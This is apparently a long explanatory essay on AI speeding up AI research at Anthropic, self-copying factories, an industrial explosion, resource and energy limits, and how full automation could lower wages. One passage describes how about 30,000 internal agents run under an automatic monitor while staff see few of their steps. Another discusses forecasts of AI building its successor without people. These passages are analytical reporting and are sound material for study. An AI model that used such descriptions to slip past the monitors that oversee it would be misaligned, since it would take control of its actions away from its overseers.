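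METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models at "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

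Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise a steady pace. METR's estimate therefore depends heavily on a few models that almost nobody outside Anthropic can test.

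### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its computing power for training faster than before. It also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

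If the 80 per cent refers to the increase above the old pace, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This roughly matches the company's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed.

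A doubling of the pace is not enough to show that AI caused it, because something similar happened in 2024, when AI tools were much weaker. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April of that year. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared several curves with the data on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. One good invention can evidently raise the pace for years without any feedback loop. (METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the acceleration it measured comes on top of most of that earlier one.)

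METR said its estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It said the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model is in practice.

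METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck, such as computing power or data, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This gives only limited support to predictions of an intelligence explosion, because the team changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information arrived and was not confident in its final view.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That seems a fair reason, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and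 METR's own staff disagreed about some of the evidence. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the benchmark scores suggest. In informal Slack polls and interviews, people using the company's strongest internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that gain. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

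An earlier METR trial showed how wrong such estimates can be. In this randomised trial, run in 2025, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR (2025) found that the tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI.

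The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown it found no longer applies. The gap between what the developers believed and what happened is still a reason to distrust self-reports. Repeating the trial has become difficult. When METR (2026) ran a follow-up with 57 developers, some held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers declined to take part. METR concluded in February that newer models do make developers materially faster, probably by more than the raw data showed, but that trials of this design had become unreliable.

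People may also judge their speed correctly but overstate its value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI made them about three times as fast but raised the value of what they produced by only 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason is that AI makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives an example. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do this. But the company would probably not have paid someone to work on it for that long, so four years of labour is a poor measure of the benefit.

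Counts of code have the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of it. Anthropic warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, so the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. People also can't review the code as fast as Claude writes it.

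Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the count is still informative. He put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The models assume that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and the assumption about conciseness looks especially doubtful, since there is little reason to keep code short when a machine can write it with almost no effort.

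### What Claude does without help

Productivity figures reveal little about how much of the work still needs people. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a number for this, which the company calls its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the definitions of the upper levels:

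| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Performs large parts of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction | Supervise |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, works out what to do, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use | Nothing |

In August, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so humans still usually directed it closely. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5.

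Some of the jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months may reflect how Anthropic measures it. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and a person or an AI has to assign each piece of work to a level. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for this and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. METR's study gives some independent support for the general picture. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

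People who "supervise" AI agents may also check less of the work than the word suggests. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic uses most. An automatic monitor checked every action before it went ahead, and a second system looked for problems afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people. Anthropic's staff choose the goals and judge the results, but they see almost none of the individual steps.

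Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

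Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect to train a real model 52 times as fast. The test is still useful for comparing models with each other and with a skilled person on the same task. Claude went from slightly below the person's result to far above it in less than a year.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave its agents more freedom to investigate, roughly, whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all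 their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### Choosing the next experiment

People still decided what was worth working on, a skill that neither of these tests measures. Anthropic tried to measure a modest version of it. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

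Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researchers had chosen badly, so a score above 50 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. At another 127 moments, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held generally, researchers would have to choose badly more than about two-thirds of the time for Claude to have the better suggestion more often than not, which seems unlikely at a leading AI company. The improvement between models is more convincing, since they all faced the same cases, although the judge was also a Claude model.

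Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company published no measurement of those gaps with that claim, so it is hard to tell how fast they are closing.

This weakness may matter less than it seems. Anthropic argues that great new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few people with good judgement could direct a lot of machine labour, and research could keep accelerating for some time even if AI never learned to choose its own questions. But staff at such a company would soon have more ideas and results than they could assess, and Anthropic reports that this has already begun.

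### Chips and data centres

I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines applies to chips as well as programs. AI has contributed to hardware too, but the published gains are much smaller. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google AI chip.

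AlphaEvolve also sped up an important kernel used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip. Training involves many other operations, so the total training time fell by only 1 per cent. AI systems have become much more capable since then, but a large gain on one component will still bring only a small gain overall unless AI can also improve most of the others.

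Chip layout has a longer and more disputed history. In 2021 Google researchers reported that an AI system later named AlphaChip could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, and the company has used it on several generations of its own AI chips. Google reported that AlphaChip's layouts for a recent one needed about 6 per cent less wiring than those of human engineers. Academic researchers who tried to reproduce the original method in 2023 found that older techniques did as well or better. Google replied that they had skipped an essential step, training the system on earlier chips first.

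These gains are all far smaller than the roughly 1.5-fold yearly improvement in computing power per dollar. They are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but they do not yet amount to machines designing a new generation of computers.

### Faster work, faster progress and a loop without people

The 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff and METR's estimate of 1.9 are easier to reconcile than they look, because they measure different things. Suppose a project takes six months of staff work and four months of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the staff 12 times as fast, their part takes half a month, and the project takes four and a half months instead of ten. The work has become 12 times as fast while progress has only a little more than doubled. (The numbers are invented, and the true gain for staff is probably well below 12.)

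In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research proposed a stricter test of such reports. It was responding to a March poll in which the median member of Anthropic's research staff claimed a fourfold productivity gain. According to the post, a literal fourfold gain would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. The post's author considered that very unlikely, and Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

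Faster progress does not necessarily cause further acceleration, and one year's growth rate can't establish whether each new generation of models contributes enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. METR saw a significant risk that the pace would rise again. The share of work that Claude leads and the gains that staff report have both been rising quickly, which suggests that the pace could rise, but Anthropic redacted much of the information that would help others judge this.

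AI development that needs no people would be a further step, and nobody has shown that it exists. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Zvi, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

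Forecasts like Todd's assume that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work AI already does. Claude's weakness at choosing goals is a reason to doubt this, because companies first hand over the tasks that AI does best. But similar doubts about coding quickly proved wrong, so Clark's date is hard to dismiss. Even if he is right, only the software side of AI development would be automated. An AI system that reached AL5 in every part of Anthropic's research would still depend on others for its chips and electricity.

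## Machines that build machines: factories, robots and raw materials

Turning a better chip design into chips requires mining and refining metals, running a chip factory and repairing its equipment. People do much of this work now, and many good new designs could give them more of it. Automating design can make human labour in industry unnecessary only if machines also do the physical work, including making more machines.

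### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Some people have doubted that a machine could copy itself at all. If it worked from a complete plan of itself, the plan would seem to need a plan of the plan inside it, and so on without end. John von Neumann found a way round this. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes his design, which has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it
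- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order
- a tape that holds a description of the constructor, copier and controller

The controller feeds the tape to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then feeds the same tape to the copier and puts the copy into the new machine, which can now repeat the process.

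The machine has to follow the instructions on the tape and also copy the tape. Following the instructions alone would produce a new machine with no tape, which could make nothing, while copying alone would produce a second tape but no second machine. Because the copier can duplicate the tape without a description of it, the tape doesn't have to describe itself. This avoids an endless regress in which each description has to contain another. Living cells similarly use DNA as instructions for making proteins and copy it when they divide.

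Von Neumann proved that the design works in a mathematical model, a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. He described a physical version only informally, as a machine that moves about in a "sea" of spare parts, picks them up one at a time and throws back the ones it doesn't need.

The proof deals with the logic of copying but assumes a supply of ready-made parts. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) point out in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* that the problem becomes trivial if those parts are complicated enough. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into an otherwise finished robot could "reproduce" very easily. It therefore matters how much of the work a self-copying factory's suppliers have already done.

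### A factory on the Moon

Freitas and Gilbreath's book came out of a summer study that NASA sponsored in 1980. One team proposed landing a "seed" factory on the Moon to build copies of itself from lunar soil. Robots would melt the ground into a basalt floor and dig up soil around its edge. A chemical plant would extract elements from the soil, other machines would turn them into parts and assemble the parts, and a canopy of solar cells would supply power.

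The team assumed that the seed would have a mass of 100 tonnes and copy itself in a year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that they chose 100 tonnes partly because NASA might plausibly be able to land that much, and chose the copying time for similar reasons. The study therefore gives no evidence that a real factory could copy itself in a year.

The team analysed closure, the fraction of its own parts, materials and energy that a self-copying factory can supply. The range of 90 to 96 per cent in its report came from earlier studies of ordinary production in space. The team aimed for 100 per cent in its own factory, which would include a seven-tonne plant for making chips, although some of the instructions might still come from Earth.

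All the designs could get past 90 per cent closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machinery, but the last few per cent would take far more. Full closure would need nearly 3,000 kilograms for machinery containing all 84 elements in the team's estimate for US industry, and 45 for a factory restricted to 18 elements. Freitas and Gilbreath concluded that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent as "vitamin parts", such as electronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

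Those imports would limit growth. A 100-tonne factory that makes 96 per cent of its own mass needs 4 tonnes of outside parts for each copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, which takes 1,023 copies and about 4,100 tonnes of parts. Suppose the factories could double every year but their suppliers could send only 40 tonnes a year:

| Closure and supply | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
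|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on outside parts | 16 factories | 64 factories | 1,024 factories |
| 96% closure, 40 tonnes a year | 16 factories | 36 factories | 76 factories |
| 99% closure, 40 tonnes a year | 16 factories | 64 factories | 224 factories |

At 96 per cent closure, parts from suppliers run short in the fifth year, and from then on the suppliers' output allows only ten new factories a year. At 99 per cent closure, each new factory needs only a quarter as many parts from suppliers, but the shortage comes only two years later. Growth stays exponential only if the suppliers' output also grows exponentially or the factories can make all their own parts.

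Measuring self-sufficiency by mass also understates how much the factory depends on outside supplies. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer's complaint that it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of microchips, which is why chips usually top lists of vitamin parts. A factory could make 99.9 per cent of its own mass and still be unable to copy itself without an outside chip industry.

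None of this shows that full closure is impossible. The factories of the United States, together with the people who run them, can make more factories. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, came close to making every part of a car from raw materials, using ore, coal and rubber from Ford's own mines and plantations. But a car is much simpler than the industry that makes it. Freitas and Gilbreath said nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

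A later proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, would start with less than a complete factory. It estimates that 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could be enough to begin. People would operate the equipment remotely, and it would depend heavily on imports at first, then gradually make more of its own parts. This seems a more realistic path to full closure, but people would have to supply and run the system for a long time.

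### The case for an industrial explosion

On Earth, the human economy supplies whatever an automated factory can't make. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that this dependence could end. In the past, a company that kept adding machines eventually ran short of workers to use them. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled labour, industry could build its own mines, power stations, robots and chip plants without waiting for workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the resulting growth an industrial explosion.

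Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect it to start later than an explosion in software and to go more slowly, because a company can copy a program at once but would need years to build millions of robots. They divide it into three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice.
2. Robots take over the physical work, and robot factories build more robot factories.
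3. Machines on a very small scale build almost any structure that physics allows.

One estimate is that having AI direct human workers could by itself raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, while people leaving office work might double the number of manual workers. The estimate looks high because it multiplies gains that probably overlap. It still suggests that automating office work could at first increase the amount of physical work people do.

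Once robots can do everything, Davidson and Hadshar expect their number to double in about a year at first. One of their calculations uses US manufacturing in 2022, when the value manufacturers added in a year was about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If they had invested all of it in more buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this. The other calculation starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of manual work a year, which would earn back its price in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one.

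MacAskill and Moorhouse get a slightly longer doubling time in a toy example. If automated factories can build an equal number of new ones in two years, and three-quarters of them work on making more factories, the total doubles about every two and a half years.

These calculations treat a dollar of output as a dollar of machinery, but a soft-drinks factory can't make machine tools. The physicist Damon Binder dealt with this problem by using US government tables of what 398 industries buy from one another. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, calculated how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made. With only one industry, the formula would be:

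growth rate = (yearly output − materials used up − wear) ÷ value of equipment

If $100 of machinery makes $90 of new machinery a year, uses up $20 in doing so and loses $10 to wear, it grows at 60 per cent a year and, with continuous compounding, doubles in about 14 months. An economy with hundreds of industries also needs the right mix of them, since steel mills need trucks and truck factories need steel.

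Binder estimates a doubling time of nine months to 1.2 years, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. If people consume part of the output, it might be 1.2 to 2.2 years. He assumes no new technology apart from the automation itself, so better machines could make growth faster. But the present economy would need several years to shift from services towards heavy industry before it could grow that fast.

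The calculation answers the objection that physical production is inherently too slow for explosive growth, but it doesn't show that robots will be able to do all the work. An online forum user who shared the research group Forethought's interview with Binder similarly commented that Binder's analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

One reader argued in the comments on Binder's post that advanced chip production would be very hard to double year after year and might hold up everything else after a few doublings. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs and that companies could begin expanding production early, but he accepted that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. The lunar example supports the reader's argument, because a small share of the total can still limit growth.

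Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This comparison is weak because a robot factory has to start with ore. Rats live in a sea of spare parts, in von Neumann's terms, because they eat complicated molecules that plants and other animals have already made.

### Ore, building time, energy and heat

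Miners generally take the richest ore first. Copper ore contained about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 per cent today, so each tonne of metal now requires about four times as much rock. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would mine ore with about 0.15 per cent copper and use roughly 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Below about 0.1 per cent, most copper atoms are inside ordinary rock minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

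Mining is a small part of the economy, so poorer ores would reduce Binder's growth rate only from about 79 to 77 per cent a year over the first several doublings. Costs would rise steeply later, but that could still be soon, because an economy that doubled every year would be ten times as large in just over three years. Oil would run short even sooner. Binder calculates that building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves.

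Construction also takes time. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If the rest of the economy doubles every ten months, materials tied up in an unfinished building for two years could have multiplied about fivefold elsewhere. Robot crews working around the clock could shorten the delay, and Binder's estimate already allows an average of six months for structures. Even so, Ord's point about minimum generation times applies to factories as well as to software.

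Energy also limits how fast machines can build more machines. A power system has to produce as much energy as went into building it before it has supplied enough to build a replacement, and the time this takes is its energy payback time. If all the energy goes into expansion, a system with a payback time of one year can double about every eight months at best, since new units help to power the production of others.

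Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, estimates a payback time of 1.6 years for an electrified economy that runs on today's solar panels, counting the equipment that makes the panels. The whole economy could then double about every 17 months, so the payback time slows an industrial explosion but does not prevent it.

Solar panels could also generate the energy used to make them much sooner. Today's panels contain a lot of glass and metal so that they last 25 years outdoors, but a fast-growing economy could use flimsy ones that last a year. Binder sketches such a system, whose supply could double in ten days to a month, allowing for factory construction and delays. It relies on types of solar cell that nobody has yet produced on a large scale, and he says that robots and chips might then be slower to expand because their supply chains are longer.

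Waste heat is harder to avoid. People use energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. Just ten doublings would increase energy use about a thousandfold, to about 10 per cent of that sunlight. If the energy came from nuclear reactors or fossil fuels, the heat would warm the planet by several degrees, even without counting greenhouse gases. Solar panels mostly capture energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, but they can't collect more sunlight than arrives. Either way, growth on Earth would have to level off, although industry could first become hundreds of times larger.

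### How far robots have got

All these limits are still remote, because robots do only a small part of the world's physical work. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, has reported a record 4 million robots working in factories. Davidson and Hadshar note that the latest doubling took six years, far longer than one year. They counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots made by May 2025. Both totals will have risen since, but they are still small compared with the number of people in mining, manufacturing and construction, which employ about a quarter of the world's workers.

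Robot makers already use robots on their own assembly lines, and chip factories move silicon wafers between machines automatically. But people install, adjust and repair the equipment, and both kinds of factory depend on thousands of suppliers that employ people too, so neither runs itself in the sense the argument requires. A robot that assembles another from bought-in motors, bearings and chips is closer to the robot with the fuse than to the lunar factory.

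Price is probably not the main obstacle. In 2026 Binder estimated that a humanoid robot cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but companies were making few of them, and Tesla was aiming for less than $20,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that solar panels have become about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total produced has doubled. If robot prices fell at the same rate, a 100,000-fold increase in total production would cut them by about 97.5 per cent.

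Controlling the robots is the harder problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general dexterity of robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. Control depends largely on software, so rapid progress in AI could improve it sooner than the slow growth in robot numbers suggests. But there is much less data on how people use their hands than on what they write, and collecting it requires running machines in the physical world.

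### Which scarcities design can remove

A stronger claim is that good enough design would make material resources redundant too. The best argument for it is based on molecular manufacturing, the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that tiny machines could build products by putting molecules exactly where they are needed. Freitas and Merkle describe one of Drexler's designs, an arm of about 4 million atoms that would place a million atoms a second, or its own mass in about four seconds. Nobody has built such an arm. Living cells show that molecular machinery can work, but they don't show that it can make any product an engineer designs.

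If it worked, molecular manufacturing could remove the shortage of skilled labour and precise parts, including chips. It could also replace some scarce metals with plentiful carbon. Davidson and Hadshar cite the human body as evidence that a capable "robot" can consist mostly of common elements. But the machines would still need the right atoms and energy to rearrange them. The most efficient iron and aluminium production already uses only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, so no design could cut the energy needed to make those metals a hundredfold.

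Ordinary substitution has smaller effects, but engineers already know how to do it. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that, with present designs, enough solar power for a hundredfold increase in energy use would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, roughly three times all known and estimated resources. Binder's minimal system would need about a sixth as much copper per unit of power. But it uses caesium, and known reserves would run out at five or six times today's energy use unless engineers found a design without it.

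Recycling helps much less when an economy is growing fast. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the amount of equipment means mining roughly as much again. If production doubled every year and machines lasted ten years, the machines scrapped in any year would date from when production was about a thousandth of its current level. Even perfect recycling would supply only about 0.1 per cent of the material needed. Recycling would matter much more once growth stopped.

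Predictions that the world will run out of a mineral have a poor record. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is hard to find a valuable mineral whose reserves people have ever used up, because higher prices encourage them to look for more, use less and find substitutes. This is a good reason not to treat today's reserves as a fixed limit. But people usually had decades to make these adjustments, while the economy grew by a few per cent a year. An industrial explosion would leave them much less time.

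Exponential growth also uses up new supplies quickly. If demand doubles every year, a discovery that makes a resource ten times as plentiful postpones the shortage by little more than three years. The Earth's continental crust contains about 132 trillion tonnes of copper, nearly all of it in ordinary rock. Mining now produces about 23 million tonnes a year. If production doubled every year, and machines could extract every atom, the copper would be gone in 23 years.

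## Why wages could fall when machines can do all work

Suppose that robots became as good as people at every physical job, and AI at every mental one. Employers might still pay people for some work if there were too few machines to do it all. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because every hour the surgeon spends typing is an hour without surgery. In the same way, the owners of machines might hire people for some tasks to free the machines for others. Wages would depend on how many machines there were, how much they cost to run, and what else production needed.

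### Complements, substitutes and horses

A machine complements workers if it makes an extra hour of their labour more valuable, and substitutes for them if it makes that hour less valuable. Many machines complement some workers and substitute for others. An excavator substitutes for people with shovels, but it complements its driver and the bricklayers who get more work when foundations become cheaper.

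Machines have eliminated many occupations since the Industrial Revolution, yet wages have risen enormously. Caselli and Manning (2017) give one reason in *Robot Arithmetic*. When a firm cuts its costs by replacing workers with machines, prices tend to fall. Customers then have money left to spend on other goods and services, which creates jobs elsewhere. Forecasters have therefore often been right about which occupations would shrink but wrong about the total demand for labour. The argument holds only if there is still work that people do more cheaply than machines.

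The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses had on farms once tractors arrived. He had already used horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to show how misleading the usual measure of labour productivity can be. If tractors replace horses and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per horse rises even though farmers need horses less. Rising output per worker is similarly poor evidence that workers are becoming more valuable.

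The economist Herbert Simon pointed out in 1965 that when demand for horses fell, their numbers soon fell too (cited in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages*, 2019). Human numbers don't adjust to the demand for labour in this way, so people would still need an income after employers stopped needing them. Unlike horses, people can also own machines and vote.

### When machines take most of the jobs

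*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, shows how machines could raise wages for a long time and then lower them. In his model, each job makes the others more valuable, so computers that do some jobs raise the value of the work people do in the rest. While computers are expensive, they do few jobs, and wages rise along with output per person. Once a computer can do a worker's job for less than the worker's wage, firms buy computers until a computer and a worker cost the same.

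From then on, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, which Hanson assumed would halve every two years. At that rate, a wage of $20 an hour would fall to about 63 cents after ten years. Meanwhile, the economy would grow by 45 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent, based on figures he considered conservative. Both happen because firms can multiply machine workers much faster than the human population grows.

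Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, look more closely at the timing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can do. They treat work as a large number of small tasks of differing complexity, and assume that growing computing power lets machines do ever more complex ones. The outcome depends on whether some tasks always remain out of reach, and on how fast machines take over the others:

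| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They rise almost in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
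| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover in about year 9 |

Wages can collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with machines doing about 61 per cent of tasks. If that share rose while the stock of machinery stayed the same, displaced workers would crowd into the remaining tasks and push down wages there. With the model's starting values, wages reach their lowest point when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks. More machinery raises wages again because it makes labour scarce in the tasks that only people can do. This is why wages recover in the last scenario, and why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment.

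At its lowest, the wage is about 36 per cent of its starting level. It falls no further because a person could still produce that much without machinery. Workers earn more at the start because they are scarce relative to the machines they use, and full automation removes that advantage.

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In the long run, wages then converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If the computers that could do an accountant's job would otherwise produce $30 worth of goods and services an hour, no employer will pay the accountant more than $30 an hour. But an accountant who works for less frees those computers for other work, so the wage doesn't fall to zero.

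Workers could keep their wages and still earn a negligible share of all income. If computers did 99 times as much computation as it would take to replace every worker, wages would make up at most 1 per cent of income, and that share would approach zero as computing power grew. Restrepo writes that in his model "we would not be missed" if half of all workers stopped working, whereas today the economy would collapse.

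### One wage in three steps

A small example shows when cheap machine labour would make people poor. Suppose a person can write one report or cook two meals in an hour, while a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to cook a meal it could have written five reports, while a person could have written only half a report. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, which means that fewer reports go unwritten when the person cooks a meal than when the machine does.

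While machines are scarce, their owners do best to use them for writing reports and to get meals from people in exchange for anything less than five reports a meal. Someone who cooks two meals an hour can therefore earn up to ten reports an hour, ten times as many as that person could write. Optimists about automation often rely on this argument, which is correct as long as machines remain scarce. But machines might not stay scarce for long, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the amount of mental work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount humans can do.

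Now suppose machines are plentiful, because anyone can copy the machine and run it for $1 an hour. A report then costs one cent and a meal five cents, so nobody will pay a person who cooks two meals an hour more than ten cents an hour. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but machines now do both jobs, and their running cost sets both prices. Restrepo makes the same point about trade between countries. A small country may specialise, but a large enough trading partner makes both goods itself and sets their prices.

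Ten cents an hour is a tiny wage in dollars, but it buys two meals or ten reports because everything is cheap. That is as much as the person could have earned on the best possible terms when machines were scarce.

**Scarce land and energy.** Finally, suppose that each meal also needs 50 cents' worth of land and energy, because machine owners are bidding for both. A meal now costs 55 cents. The cook's labour still saves only five cents of machine time per meal, so the wage is still ten cents an hour, and an hour's wage buys less than a fifth of a meal. Earning enough for three meals would take 16.5 hours. Cooking at home would not help, because the cook would have to buy the same land and energy.

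In this example, automation alone does not push anyone below subsistence. It does so only when machine labour is cheap and something that people need to live remains scarce. (Whether machines would really bid that much for energy and land is a separate question.)

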